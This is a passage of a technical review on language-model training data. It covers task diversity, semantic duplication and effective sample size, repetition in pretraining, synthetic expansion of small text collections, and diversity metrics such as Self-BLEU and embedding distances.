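The number of tasks may not be the cause at all, because with a fixed budget, more tasks always means fewer examples of each. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained students on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare tasks, which shared the other 10%. Students with more rare tasks moved to the general method, as expected. But when the researchers kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the move disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network 16 times wider, or training it for longer, only delayed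 the move.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the students generalise because they have too little data on each task to memorise it. This fits the slow drift that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that extra examples help above the threshold. The capacity limit may explain some of the disagreement, since a student that can't store its tasks can only use extra examples to improve its general method. No experiment here has resolved it. On present evidence, the boundary depends on the number of tasks, the data for each task, the length of training and the size of the student.

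### The choice of tasks

The number of tasks also does not measure how different they are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each regression task as a direction in space and varies how widely the training directions spread around a central one. It then tests models on tasks that point almost opposite to the centre. The models succeeded only when training covered directions up to about 120 degrees from the centre, which is well over half of all directions. This threshold was about the same regardless of the number of dimensions.

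Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary skills in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained students on up to 16 operations with whole numbers, then gave them 20 examples of a new one, finding the number before a given number. A student with four training tasks scored 0.3% on the new task, and a student with eight scored 72%. One of the four added tasks was finding the number *after* a given number, and without it the score fell to 17%.

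The student trained on all 16 tasks scored only 21%. Every student had the same number of training steps, so it practiced each task half as much as the eight-task student did. Doubling its steps made the practice per task equal but raised the score only to 36%, so lack of practice explains at most part of the drop. Each figure is an average of three runs whose results varied widely, and removing a task also changes how much practice the others get. Even so, one closely related task seems to have mattered more than eight additional ones. The eight-task student also scored under 10% on each of three other new operations, including zero on sorting.

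A small model may fail to learn many kinds of task at once. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences in which a hidden rule determines each number from the previous two. Their basic two-layer model could learn two rules together but not three. Larger models learned three, but none learned four. When the researchers introduced the rules one at a time, the basic model learned four. It also learned ten when a label in the sequence named the rule to use at each step. The researchers tested the models on new sequences made with known rules, so the results measure how hard it is to learn several rules, not whether a model can handle unseen ones.

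### From artificial tasks to language models

The thresholds in these experiments range from 94 tasks to more than 16,000, so none of them is a target for a real dataset. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to sort a large body of text into tasks. A developer with 1,000 templates can't tell whether they amount to 1,000 tasks, or which side of a threshold the dataset is on.

A deeper difference is that the tasks in each of these experiments share a single method. Every rewriting rule is applied by finding the first match and replacing it, and ridge regression works for every regression task. A student that crosses the threshold has found the shared method, and from then on its training tasks are in effect one kind. Many real skills have no method in common, so there is no reason to expect practice at thousands of rewriting rules to make a student better at geometry.

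The results extend to pretrained models when the tasks share a method. Zhang, Wang and Charton had Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters, replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word with a simple cipher. When trained on few different instructions, the model handled only the sentences that needed no change, and it improved as the number of instructions grew. With 9,000 instructions, halving the number of examples hurt performance only when the cut was uneven across instructions.

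*Only-IF* also compares training sets of the same size made from ordinary data. A coding model trained on 20,000 programming examples averaged 64.2% on four tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1%, but replacing 5,000 raised it to only 64.5%. A model trained on 75,000 programming examples scored 66.4%, slightly less than the best mixture of 20,000.

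For a general-purpose model, the outcome depended on the test. Training on 20,000 examples of mathematical, coding and logical reasoning gave an overall average of 39.1%. Replacing half of them with general instructions raised the average to 44.9%, higher than the 41.7% from 80,000 reasoning examples. But most of that gain came from a test of following instructions precisely. Without that test, the averages were 47.3% for the 20,000 reasoning examples, 49.0% for the mixture and 51.6% for the 80,000 reasoning examples. More data from the same source helped on the remaining tests, but the source covers three subjects, so the extra examples probably included new kinds of problem as well as near-duplicates.

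## Documents that say the same thing in different words

In the artificial tasks, a program could tell whether two examples used the same rule, but ordinary documents can't be separated so clearly. An English article and its French translation share few words, yet a student model trained on one may gain little from the other. How much it gains depends on the model, since one that can't read French can't connect the two.

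In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that documents with the same meaning act more like exact copies as the student becomes more capable. They studied this in pretraining, the stage that produces a base model.

### Comparing the gradients of two documents

If the gradients of two documents point the same way, training on either one changes the student's parameters in the same direction. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 documents from a large collection of educational web pages and altered each one in six ways. Three alterations were translations into Chinese, French and German. The others replaced characters at random, deleted about 5% of the words, or capitalised every other character.

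They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each document and its altered version. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

In weaker models, several of the alterations gave similarities no higher than the baseline, which suggests that the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In stronger models, a document and its altered version consistently had more similar gradients than two unrelated documents did. Early in training, gradient similarity was likewise barely better than chance at telling altered versions from unrelated documents. It improved as training went on, and larger models reached any given level of accuracy in fewer steps.

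None of the six alterations is an ordinary paraphrase of the kind a generator would produce. Two paraphrases may also not be equivalent. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages, argues that paraphrases carry different amounts of information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities.

Cosine similarity also leaves out the size of the gradients, which shrink as the student learns. (G-Vendi, a diversity score discussed in the section on maths problems, also uses gradients.)

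### Near neighbours in large collections

Stronger students usually train on more text, and a larger collection is more likely to contain two documents with the same meaning. To see how quickly such pairs accumulate, Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from the same web collection. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour, the other document in the sample with the most similar embedding. They defined the gap between the two as 1 minus their similarity.

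The average gap shrinks as a sample grows, even if no meaning ever repeats, because more points have to fit into the same space. For N points spread evenly in d dimensions,

average gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

The exponent is very small when there are many dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the smallest embedding size in the study, ten times as many documents would shrink the gap by only about 3.5%.

The real documents followed a steady trend of this general form in samples of up to about a million. Above 10 million, the gap shrank much faster than the trend predicted. In the same test on Recycling-the-Web, a fully synthetic collection of 44 million documents, the gap departed from the trend at about a tenth of the sample size needed with real documents.

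That result fits the narrow output of language models described earlier, but it compares only one synthetic collection with one collection of web pages. Documents with similar embeddings also don't always mean the same thing. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four embedding models for finding duplicates and chose the one Kazdan and colleagues had used, but 37.5% of the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99 were false matches. Some of the crowding in the synthetic collection could therefore come from a uniform style, which also raised the similarity of the metaphors about time.

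### The effective sample size

Kazdan and colleagues also derived a formula for how much repeated meanings reduce the value of a dataset. Suppose there are K equally common meanings, and the student trains on n documents drawn at random. The formula begins by splitting each document's gradient into three parts:

gradient = part shared by all documents + part due to meaning + part due to wording

After we subtract the shared part of the gradient, the average squared length of what remains is σ². The fraction of σ² that comes from meaning is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the remaining gradient depends only on wording and 1 if it depends only on meaning.

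The next step is to average the n remaining gradients. If all the documents had different meanings, their gradients would point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, so the average would have a squared length of about σ²/n. Gradients from documents with the same meaning partly reinforce each other, so the average is longer.

To find its squared length, take the dot product of every gradient with every gradient, including itself, add up the results and divide by n². The n products of a gradient with itself average σ² each. There are also n(n − 1) products of gradients from two different documents. With probability 1/K the two documents have the same meaning and the product averages ρσ². Otherwise it averages zero. This gives

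squared length = (σ²/n²) × [n + n(n − 1)ρ/K] = (σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K]

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of unrelated documents that would give an average of the same length. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

A dataset of 1,000,000 documents that express 10,000 meanings has about 100 documents per meaning. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is about 11 and the effective sample size is about 91,000. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is about 51 and the effective sample size is about 20,000. The table shows how the effective sample size changes with more or fewer documents and the same 10,000 meanings.

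| Documents | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,091 | 6,667 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 16,667 | 9,091 |
| 1,000,000 | 90,909 | 19,608 | 9,901 |
| 10,000,000 | 99,010 | 19,960 | 9,990 |

Each column approaches a ceiling of K/ρ. Going from one million documents to ten million adds about 8,100 to the effective sample size when ρ is 0.1, but only about 350 when ρ is 0.5.

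The gradient comparison suggests that ρ rises as models become more capable, so a repetitive dataset is less useful to a stronger student, relative to a dataset of the same size in which every document has a different meaning. A stronger student may still learn more from the repetitive dataset than a weaker one does, because it may need fewer documents to learn each meaning.

When ρ is below 1, new wording counts as new information, so the ceiling is higher than the number of meanings. That can be reasonable, since paraphrases sometimes help a student recall facts, but random typos would also count as new information.

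The formula also assumes that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients. Two tax problems about different companies have different meanings, but their gradients probably overlap because the same two subtractions solve both. If every such problem counted as a separate meaning in K, the formula would overstate the dataset's value. Kazdan and colleagues recognise that meaning has levels, from the broad topic down to the exact wording, and two documents can match at some levels and differ at others.

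### Estimating the number of meanings

A developer can't count the meanings in a real collection, so Kazdan and colleagues estimate their number, K, from embeddings. If some meanings are more common than others, K is the effective number of meanings.

The method begins with the average similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour in a sample of N documents. Let m₀ be what that average would be if no meaning repeated, and m₁ the typical similarity of two documents with the same meaning. If a share q of the documents have a partner with the same meaning, then

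average similarity = (1 − q) × m₀ + q × m₁

which can be solved for q. The chance that a document has no partner among the other N − 1 is about e^(−(N − 1)/K), so

K ≈ (N − 1) / (−ln(1 − q))

Suppose a sample of 10,001 documents has an average similarity of 0.7, and m₀ is 0.6. If documents with the same meaning are exact copies, m₁ is 1, q is 0.25 and K is about 34,800. If they are paraphrases with a typical similarity of 0.9, q is a third and K is about 24,700. The estimate therefore depends on how similar paraphrases usually are, which the researchers suggest measuring on known pairs, such as translations.

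The estimate can also be badly wrong when a few meanings dominate, as Kazdan and colleagues point out. If half of the 10,001 documents share one meaning and the rest each have a different one, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 14,400, but the effective number is about 4. Chat-tuned generators often produce lopsided data like this.

### Training on limited pools of text

Kazdan and colleagues then trained student models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They drew each student's documents at random from a pool of between 100,000 and 100 million, so small pools produced many exact repeats. They trained other students on the same amount of text with almost no repetition.

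A small pool made little difference to the smallest students, but for larger ones the loss on new text rose further and further above the level reached without repetition. A developer who tested a dataset on small models could therefore underestimate how much its repetition would hurt a large one.

A simple formula described the results well:

relative increase in loss ≈ a × C^β × K^(−γ)

Here C is the computation used in training, K is the size of the pool, and the other three letters are fitted constants. Since γ was close to 1, halving the pool roughly doubled the relative increase in loss. Predictions of the final loss were off by 0.77% on average with the true pool size, and by 0.90% with the size estimated from embeddings.

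These runs test the claim about paraphrases only indirectly. The researchers lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise the same meaning in different words, so they used exact repeats instead and called this a worst case. They acknowledge that large models trained on real paraphrases may behave differently.

Exact repeats also remove the effect that the theory is about. A document and its exact copy have the same gradient in every student, weak or strong, so the runs can't show that repetition becomes more harmful because ρ rises. The damage grew quickly with computation, which Kazdan and colleagues interpret as a sign of rising ρ. A simpler explanation is that larger students trained on more text, so they went through the same pool more often, and other studies have found that larger models overfit repeated text sooner.

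### Repeating a whole collection

The best-known of these studies is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to nine billion parameters, and always repeated the whole collection equally. Training for up to four passes worked almost as well as training on the same total amount of fresh text. Their largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

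They summarised the value of repetition as the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes through 10,000 documents of equal length are then worth about 37,000 fresh documents, and 16 passes are worth about 105,000. The total never exceeds 160,000, however many passes are made.

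This conflicts with the effective sample size. For exact repeats ρ is 1, so 10,000 documents never count as more than 10,000, however often the student sees them. The two differ mainly because the effective sample size describes gradients with the parameters fixed. In training, each step changes the parameters only slightly, so the student can learn more from a document the next time it appears. The effective sample size is useful for comparing how redundant two datasets are, but it doesn't give the number of fresh documents that would produce the same student.

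Muennighoff's formula has a different weakness, because it can't represent a loss that rises with further repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token as useful and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form,

penalty = P × R × N/U

where N is now the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and it shrinks when there is more unique text.

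For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, Muennighoff's formula gives a best model size of 950 million parameters with seven passes, while the more detailed version of Lovelace and colleagues' formula gives 2.2 billion parameters with three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3. They also reduced P by about 70% by strengthening weight decay, a setting that keeps parameter values small, so the harm from repetition depends partly on how the developer trains the model.

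In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found nearly the same combination of repeats, model size and unique text in their own experiments, and used it to explain why earlier studies seem to disagree about large models. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near 4. Kazdan and colleagues kept their pools fixed while the student models grew, and in that setup repetition harms larger models more.

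One of Chai and Xiong's experiments comes close to testing surface variation. Software normally splits a given text into the same tokens every time, but they varied the split at random on each pass. This made the student slightly worse at predicting new text after 1 or 4 passes. It helped after 8 passes, and after 16 it removed most of the damage from repetition. Surface variation can therefore make extra passes less harmful, although here it added no new content and helped only when the text was repeated many times.

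All these results concern pretraining. Repetition can be more useful in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on training models with long written-out reasoning, compared many passes over a small dataset with one pass over a larger one, using the same number of training steps. Repeating the small dataset could give better results.

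### Repeating a small part of the data

In practice, repetition is rarely spread evenly. A web collection may contain a few pages hundreds of times and most pages once. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, imitated this by filling 10% of the training text with repeated documents and keeping the rest unique. They varied only how concentrated the repetition was, from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated thousands of times.

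Intermediate amounts of repetition did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the damage peaked when about 4.5 million tokens of text appeared roughly 155 times each. For one with 34 million parameters, it peaked at about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar peak in an earlier experiment.

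Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a simple regression model, which suggests an explanation. Repeating documents a few times gives them little extra influence. With thousands of repeats, the pool is so small that the student can memorise it without much effect on anything else. At repeat counts in between, the pool is too large to memorise without distorting what the student learns.

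At the peak, the 344-million-parameter model's loss on new text was only a few percent higher than without repetition. But even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of computation, so a model trained without repetition could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. That percentage is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to only six runs. The evidence for the peak is stronger, since it appeared at every model size.

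Muennighoff and colleagues found repetition almost harmless because they repeated everything equally and only a few times, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated a small part of the text far more often. Their results are consistent. A handful of repeats does little harm, but heavy repetition can do real harm even when most of the data is unique.

The effective sample size doesn't capture this pattern. When 10% of the data is repeated 155 times, the effective size by the same calculation is about 6% of the actual number of documents, although 90% of the training text is unique. At 1,000 repeats it falls to 1%, but in the experiment the damage had usually passed its peak and begun to ease. A few heavily repeated documents can dominate the average gradient without ruining what the student learns from the rest.

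### Removing documents with the same meaning

Before training, developers usually remove duplicates by looking for documents that share many short runs of words. Semantic deduplication compares the documents' embeddings instead, to catch rewordings as well.

Comparing every pair of documents in a large collection would take too long, so a common method, SemDeDup, groups documents with similar embeddings into clusters and compares only those in the same cluster. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes its use on video. The developers sorted the clips into 10,000 clusters, which would cut the number of comparisons to about one ten-thousandth if the clusters were equal in size. Among duplicates, they kept the version with the highest resolution, and they removed about 30% of the data overall.

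Li and colleagues found that many of the web pages missed by word matching came from templates, such as tax-rate pages for different places or salary calculators for different states. These pages have different numbers and place names but the same structure, much like the 10,000 tax problems. Some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages, and in the most repetitive one, 99.96% were duplicates.

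Because so many close matches were false, Li and colleagues stopped deleting documents over a single match. Each match now adds points to a document's score, up to 8 for the closest, and they delete the document only when its total passes 10. This lowered the rate of false matches in the closest group from 37.5% to 28%, which is still high. Technical documents are especially prone to false matches because they share so much vocabulary.

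The benefits for the trained model are also uneven. *FineWeb2* (2025) used word matching on web text in many languages, and deduplication improved models in some languages far more than in others. It also improved models by using the number of copies of each document to decide which documents to repeat after deduplication, so the number of copies was a useful guide to what to keep. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for text about manufacturing, used SemDeDup and then tried a more aggressive method on top. The extra pruning brought no further improvement in a short training run.

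## Synthetic pretraining text made from a small set of books or topics

When a fact is rare in the training text, a model may need to see it in several forms before it can use it, so removing documents with the same meaning can discard useful training data. Several research groups have tested whether such repetition helps by expanding small collections of text into much larger synthetic ones.

### Facts a student stores but can't retrieve

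Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small language models from scratch on short biographies of all 100,000, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but whose questions were not.

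With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Varying the text solved the problem, but repetition didn't, even for a larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
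|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the network had been trained on single biographies, the classifier could rarely identify the employer until the word just before it. The network had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, so a question containing only the name gave too few cues. When the network had been trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read nearly all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

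The five versions contained no facts that the single version lacked, so the entire improvement came from better access to the same facts. The models also seem to have learned a general way of storing facts. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for the others too. Adding questions about half of the people to the pretraining data had a similar effect, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with just one biography each.

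### Expanding 265 texts to 455 million tokens

Real documents contain more than six facts, and the connections between those facts also matter. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested a method called EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens.

In this method, the generator, GPT-4 Turbo, first reads a text and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts. It then receives the text again with two or three of those entities and writes about how they are related. A text with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so a developer can make thousands of different requests without relying on the generator to vary the subject.

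The synthetic text came to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the original books. Yang and colleagues continued training Llama 3 8B, a base model, on this text mixed with ordinary pretraining text. They then asked the model 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books without showing it the books. Accuracy rose from 39.5% before this training to 56.2% after. When they trained on smaller samples of the synthetic text, each doubling of the number of tokens raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

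Training on the original books alone made the student slightly worse. Training on paraphrases of the books helped, but accuracy grew more slowly than with EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, so their largest EntiGraph result can't be compared with a paraphrase result at the same number of tokens.

The trained student outscored GPT-4, which got 51.3% on the same questions without access to the texts. This suggests that the student did not simply absorb what GPT-4 already knew about the books. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, also repeated the experiment using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the student, as the generator. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 at every dataset size but rose at the same rate, and it was still rising at 334 million tokens.

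Differences in wording don't explain EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrases either. About 3.7% of the four-token sequences in the EntiGraph text also appeared in the source, compared with 3.0% for the paraphrases, so both differed from the original wording by a similar amount. This comparison doesn't measure how much the paraphrases repeated one another. EntiGraph also changed which parts of a book appeared together.

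Some of the synthetic text may also have contained content that wasn't in the source. Yang and colleagues labelled 150 sentences and classed 53% as subjective, such as interpretations of how two ideas relate. The source supported 94% of the rest. An interpretation may make a book's contents easier to retrieve, or it may add the generator's own understanding, and the accuracy scores can't separate these two effects.

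### Why the gains slow down

Yang and colleagues explain the growth in accuracy with a simplified model. The source contains some relations between entities, and the student learns only the relations in its training text. At each step, the generator picks two entities, x and y, at random. If a chain of relations in the source leads from x to y, the generator writes out the chain, and the student learns how x relates to every entity along it. If there is no chain, the generator writes nothing.

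Suppose a book states that A leads to B, B to C, and C to D. There are 12 ordered pairs of entities, and the student starts out knowing three of them. It can also learn A–C, A–D and B–D, because chains connect them. A request about A and C teaches A–C, and so does a request about A and D, so the chance of learning A–C on each request is 2/12. For A–D and B–D it is 1/12 each. After t requests,

expected relations known = 6 − (10/12)ᵗ − 2 × (11/12)ᵗ

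| Requests | Relations known, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 5.9 |

The first five requests add 1.3 relations, while the last twenty add only 0.3. The total never passes six because the book contains no chain for any other relation, such as one from D back to A. New kinds of examples run out in the same way when a developer repeats one request.

The general formula has the same form:

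share known = p + C × [1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of relations the source states, and C is the share that more text can add. Of these added relations, a fraction μₖ has a chance aₖ of being learned at each step. The curve rises quickly at first, then slows and levels off.

The formula closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. This is only moderate support for the model, since a sum of many exponential terms can fit almost any smooth curve that rises and slows, and the measurements stopped before accuracy levelled off. The model also assumes that the generated text contains no errors or outside knowledge, and that the student learns only the relations stated in that text. Its most useful prediction is that learning from the books has a ceiling. Once the student has learned everything that follows from them, only new sources can add more.

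### Testing the same books with more tokens

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of expanding the same books, using up to 700 million synthetic tokens. The methods were plain rephrasing; EntiGraph; Active Reading, in which the generator invents strategies for rewriting a document, then applies them; and generating questions with short explained answers.

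All four flattened out and remained 4.6% (about three percentage points) below retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and puts them in an untrained model's prompt. This conflicts with Yang's result for EntiGraph, where results with an 8B generator showed no sign of levelling off at 334 million tokens. Han and colleagues trained a chat-tuned model rather than a base model and used a different test prompt, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

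Mixing Active Reading documents with an equal amount of questions and answers helped more than mixing the three types of document, which barely helped. Training on this mixture kept raising accuracy with each doubling of the data up to 700 million tokens, where it reached 67.0% and exceeded the accuracy of retrieval.

Han and colleagues suggest that the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions also teach the student how to recall them. To check this, they combined documents about the books with questions about unrelated medical records. The combination worked better than the documents alone, so part of what the questions taught carried over to another subject. Questions about the books worked even better, presumably because they also contained relevant facts. Questions about some people had also helped students answer questions about others in the biography experiment.

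Documents from Rephrasing and Active Reading varied in style but kept returning to the same topics. EntiGraph covered more varied topics in a similar style. Han and colleagues therefore added a question to each rewriting request and told the generator to focus on it. This made accuracy rise faster once the synthetic text was more than 100 times as long as the books. The final accuracy was 4.4% higher, in relative terms, than with retrieval.

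Larger student models needed less synthetic text to match retrieval. According to fitted curves, a 14-billion-parameter model would need about 102 times as many synthetic tokens as there are tokens in the original books, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as many.

### More topics or more texts per topic

A developer who isn't limited to particular books can choose new topics. For *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 textbook-style passages about each of 100,000 or 300,000 of these topics.

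The six datasets ranged from 0.58 to 4.43 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues gave each one the same weight in training, equivalent to 4.5 billion tokens, and added 34 billion tokens of real text. They trained student models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on general multiple-choice questions.

Students trained on more topics generally did better, but less repetition may explain some of the improvement. The smaller datasets were repeated more often, from about eight times for the smallest to about once for the largest. Repetition can't explain why adding passages to the same topics helped at first and then stopped helping or did harm, because each addition reduced exact repetition.

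Chen and colleagues also proposed a diversity score, the LLM cluster score. A language model first examines small samples of the data and proposes attributes for sorting it. It then receives 10 random texts, sorts them into clusters, and checks whether each cluster makes sense. After 5,000 such rounds,

score = average of (number of clusters / texts per cluster)

If the model sorts 10 texts into five pairs, the round scores 5/2, or 2.5. If it puts every text in its own cluster, the round scores 10. Doubling the number of clusters quadruples the score.

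Across the datasets, higher scores correlated with more accurate students. The score also rose with the number of topics, but it is unclear why. When ten texts are drawn at random from 100,000 topics, two should share a topic in only about two of the 5,000 rounds. With 300,000 topics, this should happen in about one round. The score must therefore reflect something broader than repeated topics, such as similarities in style or subject area. The students' accuracy is better evidence that more topics help than the score is.

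Asking for passages in different styles, such as a blog post or a how-to guide, also improved the student models, and specifying a persona as the intended reader improved them further. Personas did little for the maths problems described earlier, but general knowledge may need different explanations and examples for different readers. Putting several topics in one request lowered the diversity score.

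With too much synthetic text, these benefits disappeared. Chen and colleagues mixed 12.9 billion synthetic tokens with the same 34 billion real tokens and varied the weight of the synthetic text. Accuracy generally improved until the synthetic text counted as 20 billion tokens, or about 37% of the mixture, and fell sharply when it counted as more than 34 billion. At the highest weight, 50 billion, the student model would have trained on each synthetic passage about four times, so the drop may be due to repetition as well as the larger synthetic share.

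### Rephrasing web pages

Developers now apply the same idea to general web text by having a generator rewrite each page in a clearer style or another format. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters to compare data mixtures in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025).

Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web pages. But models trained on large amounts of data reached the same loss five to ten times faster when one-third of the text was rephrased and two-thirds was ordinary. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%, though the detailed search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. Separate runs at 33% did well.

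Textbook-style passages written from keywords, rather than rewritten from a source page, were less useful. Models trained only on these passages had clearly higher loss than models trained on web text, and small student models often did best when the passages made up less than 5% of the data. Chen and colleagues found that a much larger share helped, but they used a stronger generator and measured multiple-choice accuracy rather than loss on many types of text.

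The ordinary pages in this comparison came from an unfiltered web crawl, so some of the speed-up could come from the generator cleaning up badly written pages rather than from students training on the same content in more than one form. The speed-up also depends on the comparison data in *BeyondWeb* (2025), which reports that an 8-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's accuracy up to 7.7 times faster with its rephrased data than with open web data, but only 2.7 times faster than with another synthetic dataset.

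A bigger generator seems to add little. Kang and colleagues got better results from an 8-billion-parameter generator than from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one did no better. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens and found no benefit from using generators larger than one billion parameters. They found that format mattered more, and that turning pages into tables, maths problems, lists of questions or tutorials worked better than earlier methods of rephrasing.

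Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested where the gains from rephrasing stop. They started with 164,000 web documents containing 200 million tokens, rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and tuned the training separately for each amount of synthetic text. A 300-million-parameter student model improved as the number of versions grew, but its loss appeared to level off at around 32 versions per document.

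The 32 versions were estimated to be as useful as having 1.48 times as much real text. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totaled about 3.7 billion tokens, but they helped only as much as about 96 million additional tokens of web text would have. Rewriting can still be worthwhile for a developer who has plenty of computing power and no more documents.

The arrangement of the versions also mattered. Training software normally shuffles all the documents together. When Kim and colleagues joined every version of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, the benefit rose from 1.48 to 1.64 times the real data. Splitting the original into parts and inserting generated explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80. With both methods, the student could train for longer before further training stopped helping, and neither method plateaued as clearly as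 ordinary rephrasing.

These gains can last after a developer fine-tunes the model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compared a 1.1-billion-parameter student model trained on repeated real text with one trained on synthetic text made from the same source. The model trained on synthetic text kept its advantage after both were fine-tuned on a standard set of instructions.

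The generator may also add knowledge that isn't in the documents it rewrites, since it has usually been trained on far more text. Yang describes a method that rules this out by training the generator on the same documents as the student. The generator learns to write new documents from existing ones, such as a coding tutorial based on a research paper. With the same amount of computation, training on both real and synthetic documents closed up to 60% of the performance gap between repeating the real documents and having unlimited new ones.

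## Scores that measure how diverse a set of texts is

To compute the effective number of kinds, someone must first sort the examples into kinds, which is rarely practical for a large dataset. Researchers therefore use diversity scores that a program can calculate directly from the texts. The LLM cluster score uses a language model to sort the examples, but most scores either count words or compare embeddings.

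### Counting words and phrases

Suppose a developer is collecting requests for a voice assistant and has three sets of three requests to choose from. Each set contains "Play the music" and "Call an Uber", two examples from *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data* (Chaudhary, 2025). The remaining request is a second copy of "Play the music" in the first set, the rewording "Start a song" in the second, and the unrelated "Dim every light" in the third.

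An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct n-grams score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The set with the copy has nine words, six of them different, so its score for single words is 0.67. Its score for two-word phrases is also 0.67, because four of the six are different. The other two sets repeat no words and score 1, so the score can't distinguish a rewording from a new request.

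The ratio also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common words such as "the" keep repeating. Comparisons are therefore fair only between datasets of similar size.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a group of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others in the dataset and averages the scores, so a lower score means more diversity. With n-grams of one and two words, the two copies score 1 each and "Call an Uber" scores 0, for an average of 0.67. The other two sets both score 0.

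### Comparing embeddings

Scores based on embeddings can take the rewording into account. For this example, assume that "Play the music" and "Start a song" have a similarity of 0.8 and that unrelated requests have a similarity of 0. The most common embedding-based score is

mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

The distances in the set with the copy are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Replacing the copy with the rewording raises the average to 0.73, and replacing it with the unrelated request raises it to 1.

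Cluster entropy instead uses a program to group the embeddings into clusters and measures how evenly the texts are spread across them. If pₖ is the share of the texts in cluster k, then

cluster entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

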